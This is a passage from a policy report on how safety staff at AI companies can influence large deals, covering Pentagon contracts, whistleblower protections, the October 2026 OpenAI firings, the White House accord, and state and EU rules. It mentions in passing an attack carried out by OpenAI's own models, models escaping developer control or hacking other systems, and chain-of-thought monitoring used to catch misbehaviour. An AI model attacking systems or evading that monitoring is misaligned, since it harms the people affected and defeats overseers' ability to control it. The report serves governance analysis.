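|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any lawful use, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful governmental purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | None where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate oversight |
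| Safety filters | Anthropic builds in restrictions | OpenAI keeps control | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

The last row, Google's duty to adjust its filters, may matter most to a safety team. The Information reported this duty, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Even if Google gave its safety staff a veto over how customers use its models, they could not use it here because Google has signed away that power. They would have needed a veto over the contract itself.

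Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Someone presumably reviewed its Pentagon contract, but Google has not said who, or whether they could have refused it.

### The case for leaving it to elected governments

Executives at all three companies accept, in some form, the argument that governments should decide how to use military AI. Altman put it most bluntly at the meeting on 3 March, when he said that employees might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." He added that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. OpenAI similarly said in its announcement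 that AI companies must work closely with "the democratic process".

This argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not an AI company's staff, and a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier that might switch off the software if it dislikes the target. Amodei agrees, and wrote in March that no private company should take part in operational decisions.

But deciding what to sell is different from deciding on a particular strike. Anthropic asked for two general limits in advance, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from another company, which it did the next day. A safety team with a veto over the contract would have decided whether its own company offered the service and on what terms, but it would have had no say over military action in Iran or Venezuela.

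The argument also depends on elected politicians making rules. Axios reported that Congress had passed no law on these uses when Google signed, and the use of bought data, Amodei's example, is lawful mainly because legislators have not updated the law to match the technology. Where no law covers a use, "any lawful use" leaves the choice to defence officials, and in classified work voters may never learn what those officials chose. That is a good reason for a company to settle some limits before it signs, though it doesn't give employees a right to decide instead.

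### What staff pressure changed

Pressure improved OpenAI's contract, which gained the surveillance clause and the exclusion of intelligence agencies within three days of the signing. The public was angry as well as employees, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Staff complaints probably mattered most as one part of this wider embarrassment for the company. They did not change the weapons clause or the general permission for all lawful purposes, and no employee is known to have seen a draft in time to object.

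There is no sign that pressure changed the wording of Google's deal. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about it. The 600 signatories were fewer than a sixth of the number who had opposed Maven, and by April Google's executives had seen the Pentagon blacklist a company that refused. Employees also had more reason to be afraid. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that people feared retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google says it forbids retaliation and gives staff dedicated channels for raising concerns.

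Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Turner and another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, also left. Resignations like these deprived Google of some expertise, but they came after the signing and a few at a time, so they gave executives no reason to reconsider. OpenAI's employees were far more effective in 2023, when almost all of them threatened to leave at once.

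Some DeepMind employees are now trying to organise more permanently. They want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot on union recognition that would cover roughly 1,000 staff, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon.

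Even a successful ballot would not give staff a veto over contracts. When a union wins recognition through a ballot, British law only requires the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could refuse to discuss an ethics body. A personal right to refuse a project would protect the employee who used it, but Google could give the work to someone else. The right would work like a veto only if so many people refused that Google could not staff the project.

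## What safety staff may disclose when they object

Safety staff who can't block a deal can still argue against it inside the company, warn people outside it, or resign. Those who resign lose their salary and any further say. Warning outsiders may get them fired and perhaps sued, because nearly everything worth saying about an unsigned deal is confidential. Arguing internally is the least risky option, though some former OpenAI employees say they lost their jobs for it.

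### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Under such an agreement, a former employee who knew that executives had ignored a warning about an investor could not say so without risking a large part of their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

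In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted staff to be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

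Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Executives would probably keep deals from them too, since someone negotiating with a foreign fund has little reason to tell a colleague who reserves the right to publish the terms. The signatories partly answered this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, but a deal might close before that process finished.

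Going to the board can also be risky. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He says he was actually fired for taking security concerns to the board, as thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

### The dismissals of October 2026

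On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had been urging AI companies to keep their models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out as it solves a problem, and people can read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped to popularise "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

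The fullest account is a later Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. It suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The researcher worked at Redwood at the time, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation.

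OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear when writing to this researcher on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the fired researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

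The next day the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's directors and several oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

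OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with these recommendations but stood by the dismissals. In a public statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, they described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

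The three dispute nearly all of this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it objected to how he communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal about readable chains of thought with the Redwood researcher, but says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access, and she says she reported the mistake at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

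All three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and the Redwood researcher denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, since the evidence might contain the secrets it was trying to protect, and companies usually keep personnel matters private. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't read them and the researchers can't use them to clear their names. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. OpenAI says that using Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

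Whichever side is right, OpenAI's remaining staff had little way to tell which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but such fear would be a natural response to such a vague explanation. The three also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, and in mid-November named it as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company.

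The dispute was about models rather than financing or infrastructure deals. An employee who wanted outside advice on a draft data-centre contract would be in a weaker position than Korbak, because OpenAI had at least assigned him to talk to METR.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time for his own reasons. OpenAI did not accuse him of mishandling information. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

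Robinson explained why he quit in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this suits products whose failures people can repair, but that losing control of a powerful AI might be irreversible. He wanted AI companies to borrow expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted them to wait, before building much more capable systems, until the science was good enough to tell whether a model would behave safely when nobody was watching.

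OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused training that summer, but the longest pause followed an attack by its own models, which is close to the pattern Robinson was criticising.

Robinson thought that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Leaving gave him a large audience but ended his role in the next launch. He could criticise the culture without revealing secrets, but an employee who resigned over an unannounced deal could not explain why without disclosing the deal.

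### What California law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some AI employees who report dangers even if nobody has broken the law. Its strongest protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to harm and loss of control of a model that injures someone. Most safety staff probably qualify, but contractors do not, because legislators removed them from the bill late in its passage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

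The employee must have good grounds to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as helping make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

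The employee may report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate it, according to the text on FindLaw (2026). The list does not include journalists or outside safety organisations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an X post by the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private outsiders and that there probably shouldn't be one.

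SB 53 therefore probably wouldn't help the three researchers if OpenAI fired them for what they told METR or Redwood. It might help if, as Korbak believes, OpenAI fired them for concerns they raised internally. Korbak would first have to show that a protected report probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired him anyway.

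That rule matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that an employee's lawsuit for damages may be a better deterrent.

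### An objection to a lawful data-centre deal

Suppose a security engineer at a large AI company learns that executives are about to lease a data centre abroad and keep their best model's weights there. The lease breaks no law, but she thinks the host government might copy the weights. She is probably a covered employee, because preventing the theft of weights is part of her job. A colleague in finance who thinks the company can't afford the lease probably isn't covered.

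It is harder for her to show that the danger is specific and substantial. Suppose she estimates a 10% chance of theft and, if that happens, a 5% chance that the thieves use the model to help make a biological weapon. Many people would find the combined risk of 0.5% alarming for a weapon that could kill thousands, but it's unclear from the statute whether that is substantial enough. If she objects instead that the rent will push the company to release models too early, she can't point to a particular incident, so SB 53 probably won't protect her. If the deal were a Pentagon contract, the law would also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

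Even a protected report might not affect the lease because, as LawAI points out, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. He would probably still welcome the information. In his November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, he complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", The Vanguard USA reports.

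The engineer could also use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The company must update her monthly and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, so hers may reach them too late to affect a lease that closes in two weeks. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but if someone identifies her, the law protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

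She would be in a stronger position if the lease contradicted the safety framework that SB 53 requires her company to publish. Breaking the framework would itself violate the law, so any employee could report it, including the colleague in finance. Safety staff who help write these frameworks could therefore give themselves some protection when they later object by including specific promises about where model weights may be stored.

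A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would suit her case better. It covers security lapses that might let foreigners steal AI technology and also protects contractors and former employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

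### Secrecy and the people who judge a deal

Companies have good reasons to keep negotiations secret. A landlord who learns that an AI company urgently needs chips can raise the rent, and a rival can make a better offer for the same site. Details of a building's location and defences would help an attacker. Information shared with the whole staff is also likely to reach the public. Reporters obtained both Amodei's message about Gulf investors and his memo about the Pentagon.

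Securities law is a weaker reason to leave safety staff out. American rules limit what a company may say publicly while it prepares to list its shares. After the listing, insiders may not trade on important news that the public doesn't have. These rules make it unwise to announce an unsigned contract to thousands of employees who own shares, but they don't stop a company from showing the contract to an employee who needs it for her work, keeps it confidential and doesn't trade.

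Safety staff who learn about a deal only after it is signed can't assess it in time to affect it, as happened at OpenAI with parts of the Microsoft agreement. As a compromise, a company could tell a few cleared safety staff about a deal while executives are still negotiating it.

Telling a few safety staff about a deal would add little to the risk of a leak. Suppose 100 executives, lawyers, bankers and engineers already know about it, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Adding three safety staff raises it to about 64%, while telling 600 employees would make a leak almost certain.

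AI companies already share secrets selectively with outsiders. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems but withheld some categories of information, including model architectures, which it thought likely to leak. A company could similarly show its cleared staff which models will run at a site, who will have physical access to it and how the company can leave the contract, while withholding rival bids. If those staff were supposed to judge whether the company could still afford to pause a model, they would also need to see the payment schedule.

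Showing a deal to only a few cleared safety staff creates other problems. Executives might clear only people who seldom object. The cleared staff couldn't ask colleagues or outside experts for help, even if the legal wording was as ambiguous as that in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. If an executive told employees that the safety team had been "looped in", as Altman did with ChipCo, the cleared staff might be unable to reply that they had opposed the deal. The company could address this last problem by agreeing beforehand that these staff may tell the board their objections in full, and may tell colleagues whether they supported the deal but not what its terms are.

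## What the White House accord and new laws require of internal safety teams

No AI safety law in the United States or Europe requires a company to show a deal to its safety staff before signing it, though a company could choose to show it to a few cleared staff. The main rules for large AI developers cover models, and mostly let each company decide who can say no. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a stop, because developers who sign it promise not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company still chooses who makes that judgment.

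### The accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

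- Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team. The company should "empower" this team to ensure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls work.
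- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The team, the auditor and the committee all examine the controls, which are about models, so a loan or a share sale falls outside all four layers. A data-centre lease might be covered under cybersecurity if the company counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity threat. But the accord mainly addresses the harm a model might do to other people's computers, rather than attacks on the model itself, which are the concern with a lease.

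The word "empower" can be read broadly or narrowly. Business Standard interprets the accord to mean that the team checks whether the safeguards are working and, if it finds a problem, ensures that somebody addresses it. On a broad reading, this amounts to a veto over releases, because the team can't ensure that the company fixes a model that hacks into computers if an executive can release the model first. On a narrower reading, the team reports the problem, follows it up and tells the board committee if nobody acts. The narrower reading seems more likely, because none of the four layers mentions delaying, halting or approving anything.

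A good reason for the narrower design is that a team that checks an AI company's controls could otherwise have to judge its own decisions. For a similar reason, banks don't let their internal auditors approve loans. But somebody else then needs the power to stop a dangerous model, and the accord doesn't clearly give it to anyone.

### If a company ignores it

The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

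Connor Martin used to help run the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, where he negotiated binding agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies the same test to the accord. He objects that the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, he argues, because nobody could ever prove a breach. He finds that the companies say they "will" do only one thing, which is to meet regularly to set standards.

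Martin is slightly too harsh about the wording, since the accord ends with a promise, though a vague one, that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky points out that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. A company could name two people its internal safety team, let them read test results, and say that it had empowered them.

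Federal officials might still be able to punish a broken promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against companies that broke public promises about privacy. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. If a company advertised its empowered safety team to customers and then ignored everything the team found, he might have a case, but a difficult one, because the FTC would have to show what customers thought such a loose commitment meant.

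Martin's larger worry is that the accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives. Safety work competes with more profitable work for money, staff and compute, and he notes that much of Anthropic's cash is already committed to infrastructure. The accord doesn't cover those commitments, even though they affect how much a company can spend on fixing the problems its safety team finds.

### The deadlines set in December

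The accord set no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

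The companies made a more cautious pledge about their boards. Each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review the company's compliance with the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

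OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have safety teams, so they can probably meet the first deadline without giving anyone new powers. The White House statement describes the purpose of the team and the auditor as "to monitor model safety", which is weaker than the accord's language about ensuring that problems get fixed. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a team that only monitors safety.

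The auditors may also have little to measure a company against at first, because the companies will write their own minimum standards, which are due a month after the auditors are hired. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard. California may help with part of this problem. It passed laws in October that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

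The six companies could in theory use their regular meetings to agree that safety teams should review large compute contracts, but this might expose them to antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed such suits, accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. Competitors would be easier to sue for agreeing on when to buy fewer chips than for agreeing on how to test a model.

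### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws they can enforce, but these laws regulate what a company publishes more than who makes its decisions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks covering how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and "institute internal governance controls", according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires details of internal governance, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Neither law requires a company to appoint a safety officer or specifies which decisions that officer would have to approve.

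SB 53 makes a safety veto enforceable if a company writes one into its published framework, but it does not require one. A company could comply with a framework that says its head of safety advises the chief executive before each release. It could also comply with one that says no model goes to a new data centre without the head of safety's approval. But if the chief executive then sent a model to Abu Dhabi over the head of safety's refusal, the company would have broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General could seek a penalty.

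SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The second company could therefore delete the approval rule, send the model the next day, and explain the change up to 30 days after making it.

The penalties are small next to the deals. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs about $3.1 billion a month at its full rate, so $1 million buys roughly 14 minutes of compute. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties cannot sue to enforce SB 53's safety duties, according to the law firm Steptoe. The publicity from a state lawsuit would probably cost a company more than the fine.

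Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles, including governance and accountability. It finds only partial or vague alignment and calls the law "foundational but limited". Disclosure can still help a safety team, because a company that must describe its governance publicly may be embarrassed to admit that nobody can overrule the chief executive.

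New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A safety team could then have told executives that a release was illegal, a much stronger objection than calling it unwise. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's and dropped the ban.

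Neither law treats a financing deal as a safety matter. A deal that bankrupts a developer might wipe out billions of dollars in share value, but neither law counts lost share value as property damage when defining catastrophic risk.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further on auditing. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can find that a company isn't following its own framework, which would help a safety team whose advice executives had been ignoring. But executives could negotiate and sign several large contracts between audits.

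Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the same ideas, such as strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. The accord's signatories wrote only that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law "over time".

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most specific of these rules about who does what inside a company. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

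In the code's safety chapter, signatories promise to divide responsibility for severe risks among identified people or bodies. Someone at board level oversees how the company handles those risks, managers are responsible for particular risks, and other staff support and monitor the managers' work. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board independent assurance that the risks are handled adequately. Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, information and compute. Such a promise might have helped OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023, when executives were turning down its requests for chips.

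Signatories must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead with developing or releasing it. If the risks are unacceptable, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. But the code doesn't require the safety team to make this decision. A chief executive could make it after hearing from the team, much as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows.

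The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the people the code describes. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter 2026 rate, or 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, but the act gives it no comparable power over a lease or a share sale.

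| Rule | Who is responsible inside the company | What the company publishes | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An internal team and an independent board committee | A timetable for its controls | An auditor that the company hires |
| California SB 53 | Whoever the company's framework names | A safety framework and reports on new models | The company discloses any outside evaluators |
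| New York RAISE Act | Whoever the company's framework names | Much the same as in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in California | A safety framework | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | People or bodies assigned to oversee, manage, monitor and check severe risks | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

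### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Nautilus reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called for permanent evaluators embedded in AI companies, and that Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to having them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some in. These evaluators can learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but neither company has given them the power to stop anything.

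Six METR staff have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR can publish what it finds. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't block a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal for a warning about a contract that is about to close, though it may not matter much for a report on how a model behaves.

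Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to stop what it is doing, and METR's staff do not. If METR found a model unsafe, it could tell Anthropic's executives and then the public, but Anthropic could still release the model. Most companies would hesitate to do that with a critical report about to appear, so METR may have considerable practical authority over releases even without a formal right to block them.

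Evaluator access probably has much less influence over deals. Most employees don't see unsigned contracts, so an evaluator with an employee's access probably wouldn't either. Neither announcement describes a role for evaluators in reviewing investors or data-centre leases. Evaluators could still ask whether the company could afford to stop training a dangerous model for six months, but it isn't clear that either company would show them its payment schedule.

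### How these rules could reach a deal

These rules are most likely to affect a large deal through the board's safety committee. Suppose an internal team reports in March that the company can't yet protect its best model from theft by a foreign government, and in April executives ask the board to approve a data centre abroad. Any directors who also sit on the safety committee would already know about the problem and could ask how the new site will deal with it. They could make their approval depend on keeping that model off the site. The safety team's report would then have changed the contract, even though the team had no veto.

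Directors would also have a legal reason to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings that the company is breaking the law. These lawsuits are hard to win, and a merely risky lease wouldn't be enough. But ignoring a written report that the site would violate the company's published framework could put directors at greater legal risk.

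This depends heavily on when the committee meets, and the accord doesn't specify how often it should. In a hypothetical case where it meets every 13 weeks and executives take six weeks to get from agreed terms to a signature, a meeting would fall within those six weeks only about 46% of the time (6 ÷ 13). Deals at AI companies often move quickly. The company could solve this by requiring a new safety report whenever executives bring the board a contract above a certain size, but none of the rules requires that.

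The committee would also need to be able to disagree with the person who wants the deal. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who refuse him, even if they are formally independent.

Lenders and investors might be more demanding than the board. Once annual audits exist, a bank that finances a data centre could ask to see the latest one. If the audit found serious problems, the bank could refuse to lend or charge more, since a company that has to withdraw its main product may struggle to repay. Before negotiating a loan, executives would then have a commercial reason to fix the problems their safety team had found, because they would need a good audit to borrow. But a lender would care about safety problems only as far as they threatened repayment, and might prefer a borrower that keeps selling a risky model to one that pauses.

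## Proposals for a binding sign-off right over deals

No law requires AI companies to get their safety staff's approval for large contracts, so a company that wanted this rule would have to write it itself. Nearly all of the main published proposals for stronger safety powers concern models, but several contain parts that a rule for deals could reuse.

### What the published proposals cover

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which let executives decide what to do with dangerous models and let the board reverse their decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, worried that the arrangement had no veto points. A forum post by Akash, *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, proposed letting either the head of the Preparedness team or the chair of the Safety Advisory Group stop the company from developing or deploying a model,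 even if the chief executive thought it was safe.

OpenAI did not adopt the idea, and its executives still make the final decisions under the 2025 revision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The proposal did not cover deals, so even if OpenAI had accepted it at once, the two officials could have held back a model in February 2024 but could not have stopped ChipCo.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues for the evaluation group Apollo Research, covers models that a company uses only internally, for instance to speed up its own research. It proposes that an oversight board make the final decision on each such use. The board could demand outside assessments, audit who has access to a model, and pass information to selected government agencies, but it would have no say over whether to build a data centre. In one passage on infrastructure,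 the report suggests that governments could reward companies for openness about internal models with energy, land and protection for data centres.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also limit their stop authority to models and agents, but their proposed decision record could cover deals. For every consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. The challenge would have to come before the decision. If an executive overrode a serious warning, the public summary would name the executive but not the person who gave the warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the record must include the earlier decisions that made a release inevitable. Their examples are choices about training and testing, but a contract that commits a company to ten years of payments fits the description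 at least as well.

A company could record an objection and still sign the contract, so a record does not amount to a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to have the power to stop a company from going ahead, but they leave that to a later stage. The supervisor would be paid from a pooled fund so that no company pays its own overseer. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in companies keeping such records.

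Two other proposals rely on legislation. Fan and Nguyen want states to require every AI startup to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies. The committee would oversee safety audits and alignment, but they do not mention contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board that Congress would empower to refuse new training runs, but only within a project run by the US government. Her idea for handling dissent would suit a company better. Technical staff could raise objections through a channel that must resolve them, not just note them, and a representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous.

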